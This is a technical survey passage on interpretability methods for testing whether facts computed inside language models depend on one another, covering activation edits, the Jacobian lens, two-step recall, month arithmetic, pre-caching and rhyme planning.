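To check for general damage, researchers use a matched control, an edit of the same size at the same layer and position that should have no effect on B. This control usually edits a random direction, but that may barely affect anything the model uses. A stricter control edits another property that is just as easy to decode, such as the size of the city.

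The model may recompute fact A after the edit, as Othello-GPT could when researchers edited only one layer. If it does, and it still computes fact B, that doesn't show that it can compute B without A. The experimenter has to keep measuring A after the edit, or hold it at its edited value in every later layer.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in a simple case.

| Measurement | B depends on A | Directions overlap | General damage |
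|---|---|---|---|
| B immediately after A is edited | unchanged | changed | may change |
| B in later layers after A is replaced | takes the matching value | shifts by about as much as the overlap predicts | weak or wrong, with no particular value |
| A after B is edited | unchanged | changed | may be damaged |
| B after a matched control edit | unchanged | unchanged | damaged |

Replacing A is more informative than removing it, because many kinds of disruption could prevent a model from finding Austin, but few would make it find Sacramento. If an edit caused the model to pick one of the other 49 state capitals at random, it would pick Sacramento about once in 49 tries. If replacing Texas with California, Georgia and Ohio in turn gives Sacramento, Atlanta and Columbus, the chance of random picks matching all three is about one in 118,000. The overlap check is still necessary, because the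 vector for California may already contain some of the vector for Sacramento.

### Two-step recall

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether models answer two-step questions in two steps (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*). They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated intermediate fact is that the singer is Stevie Wonder. To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name scored higher there than in a prompt about a different song. To test the second, they changed that hidden state slightly to raise the name's score and checked whether the model's answer became more consistent with the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

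In Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the evidence for the first step was strong and grew with model size, while the evidence for the second was moderate on average and did not grow. For some types of question, the models seemed to use both steps on more than 80% of prompts. The test of the second step is fairly lenient, because a small edit unrelated to the question would still make the two answers more consistent about half the time.

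In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when models complete each step of a two-step question, using 82,020 questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models identified John Lennon in the early layers and his spouse only in later ones. If the first step finishes late, the layers that could retrieve his spouse may already have run.

Researchers tested whether a model can fail a question because it finds an intermediate fact too late to use it. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there, which gave it another pass through the layers in between. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one of the many combinations of layers they tried produced the right answer. A combination chosen in advance would correct fewer questions, but the result is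 still evidence that some errors can happen this way.

Anthropic's 2025 experiment on the Dallas prompt also measured features inside the model after each edit. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku's feedforward blocks, with features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and grouped related features. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and a group that promotes the word "Austin", but hardly changed a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Suppressing the group for the word "capital" weakened the general capitals group and the Austin group, but had little effect on the Texas group. If the edits had simply damaged the model in general, their effects would probably have been less selective.

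They then replaced the Texas features with features from prompts about other places. California gave "Sacramento", Georgia gave "Atlanta", British Columbia gave "Victoria", China gave "Beijing" and the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce five matching answers. But some replacements worked only with unusually strong features, which raises the same doubt as strong steering, and they tried all of them on variations of one prompt. The Austin group is also so close to the output that it is hard to tell whether it represents knowing the capital or preparing to say it.

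### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made similar swaps on many more prompts in newer Claude models. Their tool is a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the top of the stack. The Jacobian lens estimates how directions change on the way up:

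J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

The derivative is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final hidden state at position t′ changes when a coordinate of the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. E is an average over positions t, over t and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read a hidden state, one computes

scores = U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

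which is the logit lens with J(ℓ) applied first. A word scores highly if the hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say that word now or later.

Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the corresponding row of UJ(ℓ). Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of hidden states that are weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of hidden states accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

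One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens reads "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h and h* = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state, and σ exchanges the two. If the vectors are at right angles with length one and the amounts are 6 and 1, the edit subtracts 5 units of "spider" and adds 5 units of "ant". Everything else in the hidden state stays the same. With this swap at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

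The test used 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the vector for "spider" might change the answer only because that vector contains some of the vector for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' vectors instead, starting from different layers. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed the number of legs.

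The researchers also tested whether the lens vectors matter more than other encodings of the same fact. For 90 questions, they computed a direction for the intermediate fact from average hidden states, without using the lens. They split this direction into a part in the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part usually explained 10–15% of the direction's variance.

| What they swapped | Matching answer became first choice |
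|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction in the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row is a check for recomputation. Without this check, one might conclude that the remainder carries the fact to the answer independently in about a quarter of cases. Most of that effect disappears when later layers can't write the new fact back into the J-space.

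The same swap should also have different effects on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength, while swaps between number words never did. Swaps failed most often where the lens vector for the original concept was weak before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form that the vectors for number words don't capture.

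A concept that the lens reads clearly may matter only for some tasks. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" in its J-space about equally often whether it had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name the language as French. It also changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

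In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model might output next. Removing them across the widest range cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. The removal was too broad to show which intermediate fact a particular answer needed, but general damage is an unlikely explanation for the errors because other abilities remained intact.

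The lens also showed a longer chain in Opus 4.5. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top item on the lens's list was 21, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only near the end. In activation patching, the values had their effects at the same depths. We would expect this order if the model computes each number from the previous one. A direct test would replace 21 with, say, 20 and check whether 42 becomes 40.

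Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense. It finds little in roughly the first third of the model, and they can't tell whether there is little to find or the lens fails there. They also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

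Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda's account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The team found support for the core claims, but swapping the intermediate fact in two-step recall had only a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. The arithmetic and rhyme-planning experiments failed to replicate, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

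A model could produce the two-step recall result without computing one fact from the other. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capitals. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could find "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer because the vectors for France and Paris overlap. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate fact was more effective in the middle layers than swapping the answer. The explanation remains plausible for Qwen, and Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. A successful swap can therefore reflect either dependence or overlap, and comparing how well the two swaps work in the middle layers helps distinguish them.

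### Changing a parent concept

Concept hierarchies provide a longer chain of facts. For example, Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. If a model computes each fact from the one before it, changing Tokyo's country to France should also change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe. Changing the country to China should change neither, because China is also in Eastern Asia.

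*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* reports such a test. For each country, the researchers computed a direction v in the hidden states of the places that belong to it. At the last token of "Tokyo", in every layer, they replaced h with

h + β‖h‖(v_France − v_Japan)

where β sets the strength. They then asked the model for the city's country, region and continent in separate prompts. A change counted as successful if the new label scored above the original one. A label that should stay the same had to remain the highest-scoring candidate.

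The table shows the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B, with examples of each kind of edit.

| Tokyo's new country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Turkey | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| France | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

In one successful case, changing Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco in the model also changed its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa. Random directions of the same size changed the direct parent in 0.14% of cases across all five subject areas, compared with 56% for the computed directions.

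High rates of keeping the right label mean little by themselves, because an edit too weak to do anything would keep every label. Directions computed by averaging hidden states kept the region and continent slightly more often, at 86–87%, but they also produced the fewest changes.

In the last row of the table, the continent changed in 63% of cases but the country in only 30%, which is odd if the model works out the continent from the country. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because countries and continents have separate sets of labels. But the likelier explanation is that the direction for France also points towards Europe, since cities in France are European. The edit would then change the continent directly, without going through the country. Editing every layer makes this harder to rule out, because the edit is applied again at each later layer.

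The researchers measured the model's answers to separate questions. They didn't measure how the region was encoded after an edit to the country, and they don't claim that the change moves up the chain step by step. Success varied between models and subject areas. Averaged over all five areas, 30–45% of the labels that should have changed did, depending on the model.

### Two months later than May

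Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, measured the later quantity inside the model. They told Llama 3.1 8B that a conference runs from, say, January 13 to March 13, and that this is "the same time as between May 13 and", which the model should continue with "July". Call the three months A, B and C, and number them from 0 to 11. The gap γ and the answer D are

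γ = B − A and D = C + γ

where both calculations wrap around after December. Here γ is 2 − 0 = 2 and D is 4 + 2 = 6, which is July. The prompt never states the gap. Llama's first choice was right 62.2% of the time, and the right month was among its top three 85.4% of the time.

A model could also solve the problem by finding that May is four months after January, then adding four months to March. So the pair A and C could be as useful as the pair A and B.

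The researchers ran all 1,728 combinations of months in ten different wordings and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They split each hidden state into parts:

h = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The mean μ is the average over all combinations. The term h_A is the average for a given first month, minus μ. The pairwise term h_AB is the average for a given pair of first and second months, minus μ, h_A and h_B. The three-way term h_ABC is what remains after subtracting all the other terms.

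To see what a pairwise term captures, suppose A and B can only be 0 or 1 and there is no third variable. The hidden state is a single number, equal to 2A, with 1 added if A and B differ.

| A | B | Hidden state | μ | h_A | h_B | h_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

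The last column depends only on whether A and B differ. That information can't be in h_A or h_B, because one value alone gives no information about whether the two match. Likewise, one month gives no information about the gap, and two of the three months give none about the answer. So a part of the hidden state that depends only on the gap must be in h_AB, and a part that depends only on the answer must be in h_ABC.

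#### Structured terms the model doesn't use

In the middle layers, each pairwise term clearly followed the gap between its two months. For example, pairs of months with the same gap had similar values of h_AB. The three-way term, h_ABC, had almost no structure until layer 17, then quickly began to follow the answer at layer 18 (counting from 0 to 31). At about the same depth, h_AB's share of the total variation began to shrink, and h_ABC grew sharply.

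The pairwise structure doesn't show that the model is solving the problem. In control prompts, Arora and colleagues kept the months but asked only for the month after C, or for the second date in a list. The pairwise terms were small but still tended to follow the gaps, and the three-way term was negligible.

They then removed each term at the last token, one layer at a time. In a second experiment, they kept only one term and the mean.

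| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| h_AB | Largest loss of accuracy in layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
| h_BC and h_CA | Little loss at any layer | Accuracy drops sharply from about layer 15 |
| h_ABC | Sharp loss after layer 17 | After layer 17, accuracy is higher than in the unedited model |

The model seems to use the gap between January and March, not the one between January and May. Its hidden states encode both gaps, so a probe for either would probably have succeeded. The improvement in the last row suggests that, near the end, the other terms interfere with the right answer.

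Another baseline kept only the mean, which contains no information about the months in the particular prompt. Before about layer 15, the model still did well, presumably because attention could fetch the months again from earlier tokens. An edit in those layers would therefore provide little evidence about dependence. From about layer 15, the model could no longer recover this way.

#### Removing the gap before the answer forms

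The dependency test removed h_AB at layer 15, let the model run, and repeated the decomposition at every later layer. In the ordinary run, the three-way term grew and began to follow the answer around layer 18. After the removal, it neither grew nor followed the answer at that depth. Only some of the structure returned in later layers, and the term remained much smaller than normal.

Subtracting h_AB sets the pairwise term to zero and leaves every other term at layer 15 unchanged, because h_AB is the same for every value of C. Overlap at the point of the edit therefore can't explain the later difference, which must come from how the following layers processed the edited state.

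General damage is harder to rule out. Removing either of the other pairwise terms hardly affected the answers, but those terms are smaller, so removing them is a smaller edit. In one wording at layer 15, the average length of h_AB was about 3.3 when the two months differed, compared with 1.7 for h_CA and 1.2 for h_BC. Arora and colleagues don't report a random edit of matching size or a reverse test for the dependency test itself.

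Their replacement experiment helps address this problem. They averaged h_AB over all pairs of months with the same gap, then subtracted the average for the prompt's own gap and added the average for a different one. Changing the gap from two months to six, for example, should change the answer from July to November. These edits moved the model's answer towards the month that matched the new gap, and they worked best in layers 15–17. From layer 18 onward, the equivalent edit to the answer's vectors worked instead. If the edits had only damaged the computation, they wouldn't have favoured the matching month. The averages also contain no information about which two months produced the gap, so the effect doesn't come from the model storing January and March separately.

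Inserting h_AB from questions about hours on a clock into the questions about months restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the original term. But the same swap from months to hours lowered accuracy.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that Llama computes the gap first and needs it to compute the answer. However, the replacement experiments measured the model's output, while the test on the three-way term removed the gap without replacing it. A combined test would replace a gap of two with a gap of six at layer 15, then check whether the three-way term at layer 18 encodes November.

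Arora and colleagues found that the pairwise term mattered before the three-way term in six other models, but they ran the dependency test only on Llama 3.1 8B and only with months. The method also needs a prompt for every combination of the variables' values, so adding a fourth month would raise the number of prompts per wording from 1,728 to 20,736. It is better suited to problems with a few interchangeable inputs and an exact answer than to questions like the one about Dallas.

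## Information computed now and needed at later tokens, from 2024

The experiments on months followed a computation through the layers at one token position. A model can also compute a fact at one token and use it many tokens later. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The state's largest city is", attention at the final "is" may retrieve Texas from the hidden state at "Austin". But the token right after "Austin" is a full stop whichever state the sentence is about. An experimenter who removed the representation of Texas at "Austin" and measured only the next prediction would find no effect, and might conclude that the model doesn't use it. To detect the later use, the experimenter has to leave the edit in place and measure predictions at later positions too.

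Later tokens can use a stored state that the text has since contradicted. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted" and have to drop that reading when they reach "ran". A transformer computes its hidden states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and never revises them. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat "the baby" as an object in a new sentence beginning "While the nurse washed the baby". Averaged over 22 models, the effect was 76% as large as after a sentence in which the deer was the object. In the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the states of "the deer" removed almost all of the effect.

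### Preparation or by-product

Training scores a model on every token it predicts. The gradient of a later token's loss flows back through attention to the hidden states at earlier tokens, so training can shape those states for later use as well as for the next prediction. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why hidden states contain information that later tokens use:

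- Pre-caching: the model computes features that don't help with the current prediction because they will help later, possibly at some cost to the current one.
- Breadcrumbs: the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to be the ones that help later.

Later tokens use both breadcrumbs and pre-cached features. A test on the next token can find a breadcrumb but may miss a pre-cached feature completely.

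To separate the two, Wu, Morris and Levine trained "myopic" models, in which they blocked the gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training does not adjust those states to be useful later. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that should require pre-caching. The model receives a random number xₙ at each position n and has to output

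yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) with probability p, and yₙ = xₙ otherwise

An extra input tells the model which case applies. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10xₙ) once, at position n, although the answer at that position never depends on it. When p is 0.01, about 90% of these sines are never needed. The ordinary two-layer model still learned the task, with a loss of 0.096 after scaling by p. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary models after the first layer.

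Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu, Morris and Levine trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on short passages.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary model's stored states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context, so most of the information used at later tokens seems to be breadcrumbs. The third row measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. A model that uses its whole capacity to predict the next token, while another model does all the preparation, gains only 0.02.

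The gap grew with model size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. But they started these runs from ordinarily trained models, so part of the gap may come from retraining a model that already relied on pre-caching.

### Three ways to learn a feature the next token doesn't need

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing, in which the weights that compute a feature where it is useful also compute it at positions where it has no use. Circuit sharing could also account for the unused quotients in the digit models. The paper uses the term "direct learning" for learning from the immediate next token.

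These routes correspond to three parts of the training gradient. Take the hidden state h at one layer and position i. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let Lⱼ′ be the same loss with h treated as a constant, so that no gradient passes through h. Then

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ′

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ′), over all j other than i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ′, over all j

The three parts add up to the full gradient. To find where a feature came from, Rofin and colleagues train a model and find the feature with a probe. They then retrain the model with the same random seed and data. At every step, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its value in the finished model, and add up these contributions.

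Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task. The first half of each sequence is random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever of them was most frequent. During the random half, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next token, but an ordinary model encodes it anyway. The researchers used myopic training to remove pre-caching, and gave the two halves separate weights to remove circuit sharing. The most frequent token was hardest to decode when they removed both, and easier to decode when they allowed either one.

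In a harder version, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A". A model needs one layer to mark the tokens that come after an "A" and the next layer to collect them. Myopic models couldn't learn this version, because the marks are useful only at later tokens.

The method also helps explain why Othello-GPT encodes the whole board, but encodes some squares less accurately than others. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. In the models that Rofin and colleagues trained, probes decoded these squares less accurately than the relevant ones at every layer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each route's contribution, where a positive number means the route helped form the feature.

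| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Circuit sharing probably contributes most to the model's representation of irrelevant squares. A square that doesn't matter for this move may matter in another board position, and the same weights encode it in both. So a probe can find a feature that no computation uses in one position, even though the model uses it in others.

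In tiny language models trained on children's stories, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on models with myopic training as on models without it. But the myopic models had a much higher loss, 3.29 compared with 2.53. This is about six times the gap Wu and colleagues found with the larger GPT-2 architecture, so the amount of pre-caching must depend on more than a model's size.

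Retraining a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and compared its effects on the finished model:

Q = (total change in all later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

They measure change by the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the feature. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 and each of the following 50 by 0.002, Q is 10, and a test on the next token would miss most of the effect. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have a very high or very low Q. A high Q doesn't necessarily mean a large later effect, because Q can also be high when the change in the next prediction is tiny.

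Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features it relied on most tended to have a low Q. This suggests that much of what a probe can read about upcoming text comes from features that already matter for the next token, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

### Planning a rhyme

A probe that predicts a later word doesn't show that the model is planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model both to produce the word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at "Texas" might cause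 the last word, but it would count as a plan only if it also helped cause "is".

Lindsey and colleagues had reported both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the rhyme and the words before it. Jacopin notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

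Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same two effects in Qwen3 models, starting with planning only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the following word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Removing the features for the planned noun made the larger models worse at producing "an", and multiplying those features by five corrected many errors. Both edits had much less effect when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to influence the article partly through other features that promote "an".

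The results for couplets were weaker. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test whether the edit also made the earlier words of the second line prepare for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each second line and had the model fill it in while they continued steering. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in lines written with and without the edit. The edit had changed the earlier words but had not made them prepare for the new rhyme.

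In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered at a single token before the second line, using the difference between the average hidden states for two rhymes. Steering Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the last word from second lines each model had written and had the model complete them without the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

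The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen's steering could have hidden a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues left only those words to suggest the rhyme, but their test of unsteered lines might also detect a shared topic. For example, a first line ending in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely, and that line could naturally end in "light".

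Models also differ in where they keep the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the largest models they had from three families. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then swapped in hidden states from a couplet with a different rhyme, one layer at a time. Jacopin ran a similar swap on smaller models, but at every layer at once.

| Model | Edit before the second line | Result |
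|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject the feature for a word | 70% of 25 poems ended in that word |
| Gemma 3 27B | Swap the state at the line break | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Swap the state at the line break | Almost no effect |
| Models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Swap the states at the line break in every layer | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap |

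In Qwen and Llama, swapping the state of the first line's last word at any layer changed the rhyme. The line break still held the original rhyme in those runs, at least when the swap was in a late layer, so the models apparently read the rhyme from the word itself and make little use of the copy at the line break. In Gemma, swapping the last word's state stopped changing the rhyme around layer 30, just as swapping the line break's state began to change it. Five attention heads copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what those heads copied, 57% of lines ended in the new rhyme. These results come from five pairs of prompts, and they don't show whether the rhyme affects which words Gemma writes before it.

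Jacopin also injected a word's feature at the line break and let a small model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the word appeared as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Jacopin had selected features that promote a particular word, so this experiment could miss a plan encoded in other features. The swaps in the table don't have this weakness, because they replace the whole hidden state.

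### Events and objects in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tests for information about events further ahead, using 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained on the hidden states at the end of each event predicted whether a coming event would change a character's mind, a relationship or the physical world. They beat a constant guess for at least the next four events in every model. The paper also trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, which a separate model computes from the text alone, to test whether the hidden states offered more than the story so far. The hidden states had a clear advantage only for the next event.

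Steering along the probe's direction for relationship events changed how often these events occurred in OLMo 3.1 32B's stories, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. The same method didn't control Gemma 4 31B, although its next events were about as easy to decode. The study steered at every token from the start of the story, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model normally uses information about a coming event to prepare for it.

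Stories also contain facts that depend on one another. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, though no sentence says so. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, uses the rule

location of object now = location of its holder, if someone holds it; otherwise, its previous location

Liu trained decoders on hidden states from the ends of sentences in Qwen2.5 7B. A decoder that predicted the object's location directly was right 51.5% of the time. Another, which predicted each person's location and each object's holder and then derived the object's location from them, was right 98.1% of the time. This does not show that the model itself tracks people and holders and derives the objects' locations from them, because the same decoder scored 98.5% on the input vectors for the words of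 each sentence, before the model had processed them.

The decoder therefore does the tracking itself, since it carries information from sentence to sentence and contains the rule. Without the links between sentences, the same kind of decoder identified people's locations only 50.9% of the time and holders 74.6%. Perhaps the model doesn't update every location after every sentence, since attention can retrieve the relevant sentences when a question requires them. Liu's study doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. A causal test would change the model's encoding of Mary's location and check whether the football's location also changed while its holder stayed the same.

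### Dependence between written reasoning steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, some intermediate facts become part of the text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, measured how such steps depend on one another in additions with four or six digits. The method keeps the written text fixed and stops all later tokens from attending to one step. If i is that step and j a later one,

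D(i → j) = average KL divergence between the normal and changed predictions, over the tokens of step j

Suppose one step is "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" and the next is "3 + 4 + 1 = 8". If the model loses access to the first step, it should assign a lower probability to "+ 1" after "3 + 4".

Dalton compared three stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The model first learned from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from rewards for correct ones.

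| Training stage | D for the next step | D at 11 or more steps | Share of pairs at that distance with D of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.751 | 0.011 | 17.3% |
| Preferences | 1.315 | 0.019 | 24.7% |
| Rewards | 1.424 | 0.022 | 26.1% |

Most of the dependence is between neighbouring steps, partly because the method leaves the text between two distant steps in place. If step 1 produced a carry and step 2 used it, step 3 can read the result from step 2 even when step 1 is hidden. D therefore measures only what a later step reads directly. It also counts any change in the predictions, including changes in wording, so a large value doesn't mean that the answer gets worse.

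For this reason, Dalton also let the models write new continuations while a step remained hidden. Hiding only the step that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random step, probably because the step before it also stated the carry. Hiding both steps reduced the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. Hiding both steps also changed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all of the damage.

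The months experiment examined dependence between hidden states, whereas hiding a step blocks access to its words and to everything the model computed at those tokens, in every layer. The result therefore shows that the model reads the earlier step, but not which internal representation it uses, or whether it would compute the same carry internally if it hadn't written the carry down.

Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model, using 64 pairs of problems. Changing a subspace learned with distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs for the final model and 1.6% for the model trained only on examples. Swapping whole hidden states at eight tokens never produced the predicted answer. The carry may have been hard to find there. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, probes for the incoming carry averaged 57.2% accuracy in the early model and 60.8%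 in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value.

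## Whether facts depend on one another in the same order in different models

In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer about the months depends on an earlier representation of the gap between two months. If other models work the same way, researchers can learn about one model by studying another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) suggests using small models to explain large ones, since analyzing a large model takes far more resources. But the claim that two models handle facts "in the same order" can mean several things.

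### Three kinds of order

Take the Dallas prompt, with invented layer numbers:

- **Order of decodability:** the logit lens shows "Texas" from layer 10 and "Austin" from layer 14.
- **Order of effect:** removing Texas does most harm to the answer at layer 12, and removing Austin does most harm at layer 18.
- **Order of dependency:** removing Texas stops Austin from forming, while removing Austin leaves Texas intact.

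The order in which facts become readable doesn't establish which fact depends on which. The model may compute Texas and Austin separately from "Dallas" but take more layers to reach Austin. Texas would then be readable first, although Austin doesn't depend on it. A model might also use Texas to find Austin while Texas is still in a form that the lens can't read. Texas could then become readable only after Austin, even though Austin depends on it.

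The order in which facts affect the output has a similar weakness. Suppose a French prompt asks for the colour of a clear sky, so the answer is "bleu". Removing the colour might do the most harm in the middle layers, and removing the language might do the most harm near the top, where the model selects the word, even though the model doesn't work out the language from the colour. Removing a fact stops affecting the output once later components have read it, so the order shows when the model reads each fact but gives little evidence of what the model computes from that fact.

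### The order in which facts become decodable

Before neural networks took over, language software usually worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which words referred to the same thing, a task called coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. For each task they trained one probe on the lowest layer, another on the lowest two, and so on, and recorded how much each layer added:

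Δ(ℓ) = score with layers up to ℓ − score with layers up to ℓ − 1

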